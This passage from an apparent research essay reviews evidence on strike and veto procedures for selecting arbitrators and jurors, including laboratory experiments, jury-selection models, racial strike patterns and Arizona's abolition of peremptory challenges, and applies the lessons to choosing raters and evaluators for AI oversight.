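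The 27 percent miss rate for players with exactly opposite preferences is the most surprising result, since in theory the median should always win there. Inexperience explains much of this. Groups that faced these rankings in their first ten rounds missed the median in 41 percent of veto-rank results, compared with 11 percent for groups that faced them in their last ten. The figures for shortlisting were 21 and 13 percent. With practice, veto-rank did about as well as shortlisting when the players had nothing in common. Two AI debaters are in this position if one's gain is always the other's loss.

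Practice did not improve results under veto-rank when preferences partly overlapped. With the last set of rankings in the table, bad results rose from 19 percent in the early groups to 24 percent in the late ones, while under shortlisting they fell from 16 to 6 percent. This fits the theory, because a player who understands veto-rank better still doesn't know which equilibrium the other is aiming for. The lack of improvement also makes the result more relevant to arbitration, where the choice is often made by lawyers who have done it many times.

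Shortlisting had one clear weakness, which appeared with the third set of rankings. Both players ranked b second, and each one's favourite was the other's third choice. A selfish first mover whose favourite was a could try to get it by offering a, d and e. The other player would then have earned the most, 50 cents, by choosing a, but some chose d or e instead, which left both players worse off. Refusals like this caused almost all of shortlisting's bad results with these rankings, and the difference from veto-rank was not statistically significant.

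The likely explanation is resentment at a first mover who could have offered the compromise and chose not to. When the players disagreed only about their top two options, there was no compromise to withhold, and the second player nearly always accepted the first mover's favourite. The paper compares this with an earlier bargaining experiment in which one person proposed how to split some money. People rejected an 80–20 split 44 percent of the time when the proposer could have offered an even one, but only 18 percent of the time when the proposer had no alternative. Some first movers seem to have expected this reaction, since 42 percent put b on the shortlist with the third set of rankings, even though a purely selfish player would have left it off.

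Shortlisting's advantage was also small in money terms. When the players disagreed only about the top two options, pairs averaged about $1.72 per round under shortlisting and $1.67 under veto-rank, out of a possible $1.75. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2016) retested this comparison and 17 other laboratory findings. Eleven of the 18 replicated, including seven of the eight with the strongest original statistical evidence (a p-value below 0.01). The shortlisting finding was one of those eight. The repeated effects averaged 66 percent of their original size, so it is reasonable to expect an advantage somewhat smaller than five cents.

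De Clippel and colleagues offer three guesses about why arbitration agencies don't use shortlisting. The agencies may dislike giving the parties different roles, although alternate strikes also has one party go first, and a coin toss can decide which. They may believe that parties report their preferences honestly, or they may never have considered shortlisting.

### Do real parties strike honestly?

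The best field evidence comes from New Jersey, where the Public Employment Relations Commission used veto-rank to choose arbitrators for disputes between public employers and unions. Each side received seven names, struck three and ranked the other four.

Bloom and Cavanagh studied the commission's cases from 1980 and found that the two sides' rankings partly overlapped. Employers ranked economists higher than unions did. To check whether the parties were ranking strategically, Bloom and Cavanagh re-estimated their preferences using only their first choices, assuming that even a strategic party ranks its real favourite first. The estimates hardly changed, so Bloom and Cavanagh concluded that there was no evidence of strategic play.

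That assumption is doubtful. An employer gains nothing by ranking its favourite arbitrator first if it knows the union will strike him, so it makes more sense to give the top rank to someone the union might leave on the list. In the laboratory, a substantial share of players did this when their favourite was the opponent's last choice. The first choices in the New Jersey data could therefore have been strategic too, and the test would not have detected it.

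A second analysis of the commission's records, this time from 1985 to 1996, suggested the opposite. De Clippel and colleagues found 249 instances in which an employer had the same two arbitrators on its list in two different cases and neither had been chosen in those cases or in between. If only direct experience changes an employer's opinion, an honest employer should have ranked the two the same way both times. Employers reversed the order in about a third of the instances.

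This is suggestive, but an honest employer could also have changed its mind. It might want an economist for a dispute about pay and a former school principal for one about working hours, or another employer might have told it something about one of the arbitrators. An employer with no preference between the two would reverse its order half the time by chance. The same records do show fairly clearly that employers and unions often struck the same names. Strictly opposed parties have no reason to do this, so the overlap suggests that the conditions for wasted strikes and failed gambles exist outside the laboratory.

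### What each side has to know

The theory and the experiment both assume full information, meaning that each side knows the candidates well enough to rank them and knows how the other side ranks them. This is often reasonable in arbitration, because unions and employers tend to deal with each other for years and agencies give both sides the same résumés.

A developer and a critic choosing an evaluator for the first time would know much less about each other's preferences, but this would not necessarily make veto-rank worse. Gambling on the other side's strikes is attractive only to a party that can predict them. De Clippel and colleagues describe an unpublished companion paper in which Bloom and Cavanagh showed that if each party considers every possible ranking by the other equally likely, honest play is an equilibrium and leads to an efficient choice.

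Shortlisting is harder to use well when the first party is unsure of the other's preferences. In the example with five candidates, A could offer a, b and e only because it knew that B ranked e last. If B preferred e to the other two, A would get its own worst candidate. A could guarantee itself at least c by offering a, b and c, but B would then take c and A would lose the benefit of going first.

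The result is different again when only one side knows the candidates well, as may happen in securities disputes. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that firms appear to use what they know about arbitrators' leanings when choosing among them.

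## Do strikes make a panel less biased?

Leshem (2019) notes in the *Yale Law Journal* that the standard defence of strikes is still the Supreme Court's argument in *Swain* that they remove extremes on both sides. The argument holds up fairly well for a single judge, because strikes leave the median candidate. A panel of several people is harder to assess, because it may be biased either by including a fanatic or by having members who all lean the same way, even if each is moderate. Strikes make fanatics rarer but one-sided panels more common.

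### Five people for three seats

Suppose the two campaigns from the abortion example agree to let a panel of three decide whether the chatbot's answer is slanted. A neutral authority draws five people at random from the population, the campaigns learn where each one stands, and each campaign strikes the person worst for it. The remaining three form the panel. We can compare this panel with three people drawn at random, with no strikes.

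A random panel of three has a 27 percent chance of including at least one person from the tenth of the population most strongly opposed to abortion. Each draw has a 90 percent chance of missing this group, so all three miss it with probability 0.9³, or 72.9 percent.

With strikes, the abortion-rights campaign removes the most strongly opposed of the five. Someone from the extreme tenth can reach the panel only if the draw includes at least two such people. The chance of drawing none is 0.9⁵, or 59.0 percent. The chance of drawing exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 32.8 percent, because any of the five could be the one. That leaves an 8 percent chance of drawing two or more.

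Splitting the population at its median gives a more supportive half and a more opposed half. Three random people all come from the opposed half with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5 percent. Drawing five people gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns, and the strikes turn them into panels as follows.

| Opponents among the five | Chance | Panel after strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 3 opponents |
| 4 | 5/32 | 3 opponents |
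| 3 | 10/32 | 2 opponents, 1 supporter |
| 2 | 10/32 | 1 opponent, 2 supporters |
| 1 | 5/32 | 3 supporters |
| 0 | 1/32 | 3 supporters |

Opponents fill the whole panel in 6 of 32 cases, or 18.75 percent. Supporters fill it equally often, so the share of one-sided panels rises from 25 to 37.5 percent.

The increase comes from draws that split four to one. When four of the five are opponents, the abortion-rights campaign can remove only one of them, while the anti-abortion campaign removes the lone supporter. Choosing three of the five at random would keep that supporter 60 percent of the time.

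How much this matters depends on how the panel votes. Under majority rule it does no harm here, because the middle member of the panel is also the middle member of the original five, so the panel's majority always matches theirs. Suppose the population splits 60 to 40 over whether the chatbot's answer is slanted, and the campaigns can predict every vote. A panel of three random people sides with the minority 35 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. After strikes the figure is 32 percent, the same as if all five had voted. The effect is larger when the panel must be unanimous. The share of panels that agree before any discussion rises from 28 to 42 percent, because the strikes have often removed the person who would have dissented.

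### One-sided juries

Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proved that real jury procedures have the same problem. Under the two rules most common in the United States, strikes raise the chance of a jury drawn entirely from one end of the spectrum of opinion. Flanagan also proved that no strike procedure unambiguously makes such juries less likely.

Moro and Van der Linden (2022) extended part of this result in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*. They showed that if the lawyers see everyone before striking and have equal numbers of strikes, any lopsided jury becomes more likely, not just a unanimous one. The calculation is the same as for the five-person case, with larger numbers. If each side strikes six people from a pool of 24, the remaining jury of 12 has at least nine members from a given half of the population whenever the pool had at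 least 15. The chance of such a jury is 15.4 percent, compared with 7.3 percent if jurors are chosen at random. The chance that all 12 come from a given half is still small, but it rises from 0.02 to 1.1 percent. These figures don't depend on how opinion is distributed, because half the population is always below the median.

Strikes can also favour one party even when both have the same number. Flanagan found that they help the prosecution if conviction requires a unanimous jury and jurors' leanings are spread symmetrically around the average. In the five-person example, if half the population would convict and the lawyers can predict every vote, strikes raise the chance of three votes to convict from 12.5 to 18.75 percent. The chance of three votes to acquit rises just as much, and split panels become rarer. Models of this kind usually assume that each side cares only about the chance of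 conviction, so a split jury is as good for the defendant as an acquittal. In practice, a defendant who fears a retrial might prefer an acquittal.

Letting the parties choose some jurors as well as remove others can prevent lopsided results. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (Takatsuji, 2026) gives the example of a court that needs ten jurors from 100 people, 70 "blue" and 30 "red". One side prefers blue jurors and the other prefers red. Under the strike system used everywhere in the United States except Arizona, each side would get 45 strikes, and the blue side could remove every red candidate. If each side instead picks five jurors, the red side can fill half the jury with reds.

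Takatsuji's solution is to alternate strikes and picks at the right rate. Here, the blue side gets about nine strikes for every juror the red side picks. After 27 strikes and three picks, no reds are left in the pool and three are on the jury, which is exactly their share. The same timing prevents the red side from getting a fourth. Neither side needs to trust the other, or even say which characteristic it cares about. But the guarantee depends on who the original 100 people are, since a side with few sympathisers among them is entitled to few seats.

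### A moderate middle or two camps?

A one-sided panel might be three people just to one side of the centre or three committed members of the same camp. Ford (2010) models each case in *Modeling the Effects of Peremptory Challenges on Jury Selection and Jury Verdicts*. In both models, the jury has 12 members, the two sides have equal numbers of strikes, and the lawyers strike rationally rather than out of prejudice.

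Ford modelled each juror as having some probability of voting to convict in a typical criminal case, which the lawyers know. He had no data on how these probabilities are distributed among real jurors, so he used a curve with most people near the middle and an average of 55.56 percent. With 24 strikes a side and 60 people to choose from, the average juror's probability rose only to 55.96 percent, because strikes pull the jury towards the median, which was almost the same as the average on this curve. On a much more lopsided curve, the average rose from 83.3 to 86.9 percent.

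The range of views on each jury changed more. Without strikes, the members of an average jury ranged from 30 to 80 percent likely to convict, compared with 52 to 60 percent when each side had 24 strikes.

In Ford's other model, every potential juror will either convict or acquit in the case at hand, and the lawyers know which. Strikes then strengthen whichever group is larger.

| Share of population in the larger camp | Its seats out of 12, no strikes | 6 strikes a side | 24 strikes a side |
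|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 55% | 6.6 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 65% | 7.8 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

With 24 strikes a side, a camp with 35 percent of the population gets less than half a seat on average. Strikes also skew juries when the population is evenly split, because they magnify chance imbalances in the jury pool. With 36 strikes a side, which Ford calls large but not unheard of, 44 percent of juries have at least ten members from the same camp, compared with about 15 percent with six strikes a side and about 4 percent with none.

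The number of strikes relative to the number of potential jurors matters most. If each side has 12 strikes and the court considers 36 people, each side can remove the third it likes least. If the court instead considers 60 people and draws the jury at random from those not struck, each side can remove only the fifth it likes least. A court or developer could therefore weaken strikes by enlarging the group instead of cutting the number of strikes.

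Under Ford's two models, strikes can make verdicts more or less consistent from one panel to the next, depending on how evaluators' views are distributed. In the earlier example, evaluators' estimates of an AI model's danger follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a panel reports the average of three estimates, its result has a standard deviation of 5.8 points when the three are random and 4.8 when strikes leave the middle three of five, so strikes make these panels more alike. If the population instead splits evenly into two camps, the number of seats one camp wins on a panel of three has a standard deviation of 0.87 without strikes and 1.0 with them, so strikes make panels less alike.

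Strikes therefore work best when most people are moderate and a few are extreme. But political campaigns are most likely to demand strikes on questions that divide the population into opposing camps.

### Seeing everyone first or one at a time

American courts let lawyers use their strikes in two main ways. In a struck-jury system, lawyers question all the potential jurors before striking any. Under strike and replace, the court presents one potential juror or a small group at a time, and lawyers must decide whether to strike without knowing who will come next.

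Ford quotes a newspaper column about a lawyer choosing a jury for a malpractice case against a cardiologist. The lawyer struck a nurse from the jury, and a physician's husband replaced her. He struck the husband too and got a cardiology student. By then he had no strikes left, and he complained that he wanted the nurse back.

Brams and Davis (1978), in *Optimal Jury Selection*, worked out when such a lawyer should strike a candidate. The decision depends on how likely the candidate is to vote to convict, how many seats remain and how many strikes each side has left. Moro and Van der Linden used this result to compare the two systems. They assumed that both sides learn each candidate's probability of voting to convict by questioning her, agree on that probability, and treat jurors' votes as independent. They also assumed that the prosecution tries to maximise the chance that all 12 jurors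 convict, and the defence tries to minimise it.

They simulated 50,000 juries for each set of conditions, giving each side six strikes. In some simulations, a tenth of the population belonged to a minority that was less inclined to convict. The table shows how often a jury included an extreme juror, meaning someone from the tenth of the population least likely to convict, and how often it included a member of the minority.

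| Jury includes at least one | No strikes | One at a time | Everyone seen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme juror | over 70% | 27–29% | under 1% |
| Minority member, groups sharply divided | 72% | 17% | 2% |
| Minority member, groups mildly divided | 72% | 67% | 64% |

Letting both sides see everyone before they strike is far better at keeping out extremes, because neither side wastes a strike on someone moderately bad before someone worse appears. But if nearly everyone in a minority holds views that the majority would call extreme, this procedure also removes the minority. The simulated lawyers consider only how people would vote, but real lawyers also strike people because of their race, which is a separate problem. The two sides may also target different groups. In the 277 civil trials analysed in *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009), their strikes cancelled out and left the juries'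 racial make-up unchanged overall.

Moro and Van der Linden suggest easing the trade-off by showing the parties everyone but giving them fewer strikes. One set of their simulations used a population with a 20 percent minority and allowed from 2 to 18 strikes under the one-at-a-time system. For each of those numbers, some smaller number of strikes under the struck-jury system both excluded extreme jurors more often and included minority members more often. They caution that this isn't true of every population.

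The one-at-a-time system can do worse than a random draw. Moro and Van der Linden found this in a simulation with one seat, one strike per side and a population in which three quarters of candidates were almost certain to acquit. The prosecution often used its only strike immediately and had none left when another such candidate appeared. Moro and Van der Linden found such failures only in extremely lopsided populations.

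### How well do lawyers spot hostile jurors?

In all these models, the lawyers have good information about the candidates. In the 1970s Hans Zeisel and Shari Seidman Diamond tested how well real lawyers strike, using 12 criminal trials in a federal court in Chicago. According to Ford, they assembled mock juries for these trials, with half the mock jurors being people the lawyers had struck and half drawn at random from people the lawyers had never questioned. They compared the mock jurors' votes with those of the real jurors and worked out how a jury chosen without strikes would have divided.

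They scored each side's strikes from −100, for removing the jurors most favourable to itself, to +100, for the best possible choices. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, so their strikes achieved essentially nothing. Defence lawyers averaged +17, but Ford calculated that, with so few trials, this could easily have been luck.

The averages hide large differences between trials. Prosecutors' scores ran from −61 to +62 and defence lawyers' from −62 to +48. When one lawyer did well and the other did badly, the strikes could change the jury a great deal. In two trials, they cut the chance of a guilty verdict by 30 and 72 percent, and both juries returned acquittals that the judge called "without merit". In one of these trials, a jury chosen without strikes would have started with eight votes to convict and four to acquit, but the strikes changed that to four to convict and eight to acquit.

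Later accounts of the experiment differ. Ford says the mock jurors sat through the trials, while *Down to the Last Strike* (Kostyshak and Sukhatme, 2025) says they heard abridged facts. It also says only that strikes appeared to change at least one verdict. One or two changed verdicts in 12 is a large share if it is typical, but 12 trials in one court can't show that it is.

Ford also cites Michael Finkelstein and Bruce Levin's study of 16 federal trials in New York, in which the two sides handed in their strikes at the same time. Both sides often struck the same person. Since a juror can hardly be the worst choice for both the prosecution and the defence, Finkelstein and Levin concluded that almost all the strikes were guesses.

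Lawyers often have little information when deciding which prospective jurors to strike. In a 1977 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, federal judges said they typically spent less than half an hour questioning a whole group of prospective jurors. In the same survey, 84 percent said that jury selection should, at least ideally, not be part of the contest between the lawyers.

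Lawyers who guess at jurors' leanings won't reliably remove extremists or eliminate a minority camp, so their ignorance limits both the good and the harm that strikes can do. Ford expected lawyers' predictions to improve, and pointed to JuryQuest, a program released in 2005 that predicts jurors' leanings from seven characteristics such as age, occupation and previous jury service. The parties to a dispute over AI raters could know much more. If they can see a rater's past judgments, they may have thousands of examples of how she decides, which would bring them much closer to the well-informed lawyers in Ford's models.

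### Does it matter who sits?

Kostyshak and Sukhatme looked for more recent evidence in 567 criminal cases that began jury selection between 2015 and 2017 in a racially diverse Florida county. Each case had one defendant and a jury of six. The county assigns potential jurors to cases at random, so some defendants draw a more hostile group than others. No record shows how hostile a group is, but the lawyers question everyone and can form an opinion. Kostyshak and Sukhatme reasoned that a defence lawyer who uses every strike has probably drawn a worse group than one who leaves a strike unused.

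They therefore compared 185 defendants whose lawyers used all their strikes with 125 whose lawyers used all but one. Defendants whose lawyers ran out were convicted on a larger share of their charges, by about 12 percentage points. The gap was 18 to 20 points for Black defendants and 4 to 7 points for other defendants, and the smaller gap could have been due to chance. However, the sample was too small to show that the effect differs by race. Prosecutors who ran out of strikes did not do measurably worse.

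Weak lawyers, or lawyers with guilty clients, might both strike more jurors and lose more cases, so Kostyshak and Sukhatme checked for this in several ways. The gap remained when they accounted for the lawyers' experience, the type of evidence and the judge, and when they looked only at public defenders. They found no gap between defendants with one strike left and those with two left, where one would also expect a gap if heavy striking were simply a sign of a weak case. Some other checks weakened the result. For example, among cases that reached a verdict, the gap was no longer statistically significant when they counted conviction on any charge as a loss. I think the luck of the draw probably changed some of these verdicts, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

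This finding reflects better on lawyers' judgment than the Chicago experiment does, since the defence lawyers who ran out of strikes seem to have been right to worry. The two findings are compatible because a lawyer may be able to tell that a group is hostile overall without knowing which members will vote against her client. Florida lawyers also know who will replace anyone they strike, which makes their choices easier.

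Kostyshak and Sukhatme suggest that more strikes would make verdicts more consistent, because fewer defendants would be stuck with a hostile group. In Ford's model, where jurors divide into two camps, giving both sides more strikes would instead produce more lopsided juries. The Florida data can't settle this, because the number of strikes didn't change during the study. Kostyshak and Sukhatme are probably right if most jurors there are moderates and a few are extremists. If the jurors divide into camps, extra strikes for both sides could make verdicts less consistent.

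None of this shows whether strikes make verdicts more accurate. Ford suspects they make verdicts less accurate, partly because jurors with similar views have less to teach one another. He notes that federal juries convicted in 84 percent of trials between 1989 and 2002, while judges sitting alone convicted in 55 percent. If judges are usually right, and strikes push juries further towards conviction, juries chosen at random might make fewer mistakes. But Ford concedes that the cases heard by judges may differ from those heard by juries, and no court has a list of which defendants were really guilty. AI developers can test accuracy by giving panels questions with known answers and counting the mistakes with and without strikes.

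## Whom do strikes exclude, and what happened where they were abolished?

A lawyer who has spent only a few minutes with a prospective juror may not know how she would vote, but can usually guess her race, sex and approximate age. If those traits are even loosely related to how people vote, a lawyer who knows nothing else about the jurors does best by striking them according to group.

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another lean towards acquittal. A prosecutor who knows only each person's group will strike members of the first, although two in five of them lean towards conviction. Now suppose he can also ask whether they trust the police. Of those who lean towards acquittal, 75 percent say no, compared with 25 percent of those who lean towards conviction. The table shows the chance that each kind of person leans towards acquittal.

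| | Distrusts the police | Trusts the police |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 82% | 33% |
| Second group | 67% | 18% |

The answer now matters more to the prosecutor than the group. But between two people who gave the same answer, the prosecutor still prefers the one from the second group. Better information weakens the incentive to strike by group, but only very good information removes it.

A 2018 study by Flanagan, cited in *Adversarial Selection* (2026), found that the demographic make-up of a randomly drawn jury pool affects the chance of conviction and that lawyers adjust their strikes to the pool's make-up.

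### Strike rates by race

In a study of 173 death penalty trials in North Carolina, Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien found that prosecutors struck 52.6 percent of eligible Black prospective jurors and 25.7 percent of all others. McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, cite this among several studies with similar results.

Prosecutors in one Mississippi court district struck Black prospective jurors at a rate 37 percentage points higher than the rate for comparable white candidates, with a margin of error of about five points. Guo (2026), in *Batson's Blind Spot*, calculated this gap for 2,282 prospective jurors, using records that journalists had collected for 1992 to 2017. To test whether Black candidates were struck more often because of some other trait that worried prosecutors, such as a relative in prison, Guo adjusted for 120 factors,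 including candidates' answers to lawyers' questions, the judge and the type of crime.

Defence lawyers tend to show the opposite racial pattern from prosecutors in their strikes. McMurdie and colleagues report that in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2019, prosecutors struck Black people at a rate 40 percent above their share of the jury pool. Defence lawyers struck them at a rate more than 57 percent below it, and struck white people disproportionately.

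The effects of such strikes on the jury's racial make-up can cancel out, as they did in the 277 civil trials mentioned earlier. Suppose a court needs 12 jurors from 20 white and four Black candidates, and each side has six strikes. The prosecution strikes two Black and four white people, and the defence strikes six white people. That leaves ten white jurors and two Black ones, the same proportions as before. Yet the prosecution has struck half of the Black candidates and only a fifth of the white ones.

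The two sides' strikes can easily fail to cancel out when one group is small. The prosecution could have removed all four Black candidates with two strikes left over, while the defence could remove at most six of the 20 white ones. Even if the proportions stay the same, the prosecution will have tried to keep the two Black candidates most likely to convict, so the jury may still lean differently from the pool.

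### Why the ban is hard to enforce

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race. Later rulings extended the ban to strikes by any party and to strikes based on sex. A party that objects to a strike must first point to facts that suggest discrimination, such as a run of strikes against Black candidates. The other side must then give a neutral reason for the strike. Finally, the judge decides whether the strike was deliberate discrimination.

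Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, quote Justice Stephen Breyer's criticism of all three steps in a 2005 case. He argued that lawyers can discriminate freely as long as they stay below the threshold for an objection. The reason they then give must be neutral, but it need not be "persuasive, or even plausible". Finally, the judge has to second-guess an instinct whose basis the lawyer may not be aware of. *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges* (2022) gives examples of the reasons lawyers offer: disapproval of one juror's shoes, another juror being too quiet, and a third being too loud.

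A judge who doubts a lawyer's reason for a strike usually has few strikes to compare, and often sees only the trial in front of her. In the example with 24 candidates, six random strikes would remove at least two of the four Black people a quarter of the time, so the prosecution's two strikes prove very little. If the same prosecutor did this in ten such trials, he would have struck 20 Black candidates. Random strikes would remove about ten on average, and 20 or more less than once in a thousand times.

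Even a stark pattern of strikes in a single trial may not resolve a dispute quickly. In the case Breyer was discussing, prosecutors had struck ten of the 11 qualified Black candidates. The dispute took 17 years and involved 23 judges, 16 of whom found no violation. In Arizona, appeals courts found an error in only 4.4 percent of the decisions that addressed the merits of a *Batson* claim, and sent another 2.5 percent back for further findings. A low success rate could equally mean that most of the disputed strikes were lawful or that the test misses most of the unlawful ones.

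A neutral reason can also be true and still hide discrimination. Guo found that the racial gap was widest among candidates who knew the defendant or had a friend or relative who had been accused of a crime. Prosecutors have an obvious neutral reason for striking such people, but they seem to have acted on it more often when the person was Black. Lawyers can also search for reasons to strike someone by asking more questions. In the trials of Curtis Flowers, whom one Mississippi prosecutor tried six times for the same murders, Black candidates faced an average of 29 questions each, while white people who ended up on the jury faced an average of one.

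Washington State changed the test in 2018, and California did so in 2020. An objecting party no longer has to show a suspicious pattern first or prove intent, and some common reasons for a strike, such as a juror's distrust of the police, are presumed invalid. In Washington, the judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer "could" see race as a factor, while California's standard is "would". Washington's appeals courts rejected only one strike between 1995 and 2017, but McMurdie and colleagues count at least eight since the change. Critics of the Washington rule object that almost anything "could" be a factor, and others expect lawyers to learn which reasons still work.

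### Arizona abolishes strikes

Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted in *Batson* that only abolition would end discriminatory strikes. The United Kingdom abolished strikes in 1988 and Canada in 2019. Arizona became the first American state to follow, on 1 January 2022. Frampton and Osowski (2024), in *The End of Batson?*, call Arizona's abolition the most radical change to the American jury in nearly 35 years.

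Arizona kept challenges for cause and made them easier to use. Its new rules require judges to give lawyers enough time to question jurors, encourage written questionnaires, and discourage judges from coaxing doubtful jurors into promising to be fair. Studies of the reform therefore measure the combined effect of these changes and the loss of strikes.

Halper and Kashner compared jury trials in Maricopa County, where more than 60 percent of Arizonans live, with trials in New Mexico, which kept strikes. Between 2018 and 2021, Maricopa juries were about 8 percentage points more likely to convict Hispanic defendants than other defendants facing the same charge in the same year. From 2022 to mid-2024, they were about 6 points less likely. The gap in New Mexico hardly changed. Relative to New Mexico, the Maricopa gap fell by 13.3 points, with a standard error of 5, so the true fall could plausibly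 be from about 4 to 23 points.

Halper and Kashner had no direct record of defendants' ethnicity, so they counted a defendant as Hispanic if most people with the same surname are. For about 93 percent of defendants, the surname strongly suggested whether they were Hispanic. Random errors in this method would make the effect look smaller than it was. If a tenth of the people in each category belonged in the other, a true fall of 16.6 points would appear as a fall of 13.3.

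A more serious worry is that abolition may have changed which cases went to trial. Halper and Kashner assume that Hispanic defendants' cases stayed as strong relative to other defendants' as they were before. If Hispanic defendants expected friendlier juries, more of those with weak defences may have risked a trial, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. If more of those with strong defences went to trial, the estimate would be too high. The researchers found no significant change in how often Hispanic defendants went to trial or pleaded guilty. This is only partly reassuring. Just one charge in 80 reaches a jury in Maricopa County, so the mix of cases at trial could change a good deal without a visible change in the totals.

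They also looked at trials decided by a judge alone, which abolition should not have affected. The ethnic gap in those trials did not change significantly, but the standard error was 22 points, so this check could easily have missed a fall of 13 points. Their comparison of courtrooms is more convincing. Before 2022, judges whose trials had a large ethnic gap in one period tended to have a large gap in the next, but this pattern disappeared afterwards. A general shift in local attitudes would probably have narrowed the gap in every courtroom and left the same judges with the largest gaps.

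### Juries, mistrials and delays

McMurdie and colleagues studied how the courts coped after Arizona abolished strikes. McMurdie, an Arizona appeals judge, co-wrote the petition to abolish them, so he had a stake in the findings. The article compares Maricopa County before and after the reform but doesn't include a second state for comparison.

| Maricopa County | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries unable to agree | 27 of 409 | 13 of 195 |
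| Criminal mistrials | 23 of 451 | 3 of 195 |
| Charges ending in conviction, among jury verdicts | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average days spent choosing a jury | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Average length of a criminal trial, in days | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Average number of prospective jurors per juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The share of criminal juries that deadlocked stayed at just under 7 percent, although opponents of the reform had warned that biased jurors would be seated and prevent juries from agreeing. Only 13 juries deadlocked after the reform, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 percent. That range rules out a very large increase but not a moderate one.

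Criminal juries became somewhat more diverse. The number of jurors identifying as people of colour rose by 6 percent and the number identifying as Hispanic by 15 percent. On civil juries, the number identifying as people of colour rose by 15 percent, while the number identifying as Hispanic fell by 4 percent. McMurdie and colleagues acknowledge that higher juror pay, the new questionnaires and the pandemic may all have affected these results.

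The changes in jury make-up look too small to explain the whole fall in the conviction gap. Fewer than 20 percent of jurors were Hispanic in 2019, so if the 15 percent is a relative increase, it adds less than three percentage points, or about a third of a seat on a jury of 12. Perhaps the 13-point estimate is too high. Strikes may also have selected jurors for something other than ethnicity, such as trust in the police, or the fuller questioning may have exposed more jurors who were biased. Halper and Kashner could not separate these explanations because they had no data on the jurors. Separating them requires data on both jury make-up and case outcomes. Arizona State University's *RAPID*, a federally funded project that ended in November 2024, covered both.

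A smaller gap also does not mean that verdicts are more accurate. Equal conviction rates would be fair only if the evidence against the two groups were equally strong. The six-point gap in the other direction may be due to chance, weaker prosecutions of Hispanic defendants, or juries that are now too lenient towards them.

### The case for keeping strikes

Harawa (2025), in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives*, argues that abolishing strikes may harm some of the people it is supposed to help. Suppose a prospective juror hesitates when a lawyer asks whether she would believe a police officer over a Black defendant, then says she can be fair. The judge may not notice the hesitation, or may be unwilling to label her a racist because of it. The challenge for cause fails, and without strikes the defendant has to accept her. Harawa adds that strikes give defendants a little control over a process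 in which they otherwise have almost none.

He also expects discrimination to move into challenges for cause. Thomas Frampton found that prosecutors in 317 Louisiana trials were 3.24 times as likely to remove a Black candidate for cause as a white one. In 83 Mississippi trials, prosecutors were 6.8 times as likely to challenge a Black candidate for cause as a white one. Grounds such as distrust of the police or financial hardship apply more often to Black people, and judges have wide discretion to accept them.

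These figures come from courts that still allowed strikes, so they show that removals for cause can exclude people by race, but not that abolishing strikes makes this worse. In Arizona, the drop in the non-white share between the original pool and the final criminal jury was about a third smaller after abolition. That measure includes removals for cause, so if some discrimination shifted to them, it does not seem to have cancelled the gain.

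Kostyshak and Sukhatme found that Florida defendants fared worse when their lawyers ran out of strikes, which supports Harawa's point that strikes can protect defendants. This is compatible with the Arizona result, because a defendant may benefit from his own strikes but lose more from the prosecutor's. If so, abolishing both would help him on balance, and abolishing only the prosecutor's would help him more.

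Harawa favours considering that, along with stronger versions of *Batson*. He argues that a prosecutor's office can keep a group off juries in one trial after another, while a defendant affects only his own, and that the Constitution guarantees an impartial jury to the defendant rather than the state. His argument depends on this imbalance between prosecutor and defendant, so it would not justify taking strikes from one of two political campaigns. It might apply to an AI developer that chooses raters every week and faces a different critic each time.

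Arizona's experience suggests that better questioning can replace some of the protection that strikes gave defendants. Gordon's *Evaluating the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges in Arizona* (2024) drew on early court decisions and interviews with public defenders, and concluded that the reform was workable, largely because of wider changes to questioning. Arizona's judges and trial lawyers remain divided over the reform.

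### Checking strikes against raters

A developer that let opposing parties strike raters would first have to decide which grounds to forbid. Race is easy to rule out, but religion is much harder in a dispute about abortion, because it is closely tied to the opinions the campaigns care about. If the abortion-rights campaign may not strike people for being Catholic but may strike them for opposing abortion, it can still remove many Catholics. If opinions are also off limits, few grounds for strikes would remain. A workable compromise might be to allow strikes only against raters who applied a double standard when marking mirrored sample answers.

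A reason of this kind is only useful if someone checks that the party applies it to everyone. Suppose a campaign strikes 20 of 200 raters for inconsistent marking, and their marks confirm that all 20 were inconsistent. That would satisfy *Batson*'s second step. But suppose 50 of the 200 were equally inconsistent, 10 from a religious minority and 40 from outside it, and the campaign struck all 10 from the minority but only 10 of the others. The reason was true every time, yet an inconsistent rater from the minority was four times as likely to be struck, which only a comparison with the raters who stayed can reveal.

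That comparison requires data on raters' backgrounds, which a neutral body could hold without showing it to the parties. It also requires enough strikes to tell a pattern from luck. This is easy with thousands of raters, but a dispute over a single debate judge is as hard to assess as a single trial. The checker would therefore have to combine a party's strikes across many disputes. The record should also include removals for cause and the questions put to each rater, since Frampton's figures and the Flowers trials show that exclusion can happen there too.

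The check should also look at effects instead of intentions, as Washington's rule does. If an AI system recommends the strikes, its stated reason may not be the actual one, and deleting race or religion from its data would not solve the problem. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), a comparison of human and algorithmic jury selection, warns that predictive models can infer protected traits from other information. For instance, a rater's postcode or style of English might reveal much of the deleted information.

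A bad strike would be far easier to correct in AI oversight than in court, where a successful appeal can mean a new trial years later. The developer could reinstate the rater, collect the comparisons she missed and retrain the reward model with them.

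## What happens when judges want to be chosen again or one side knows them better?

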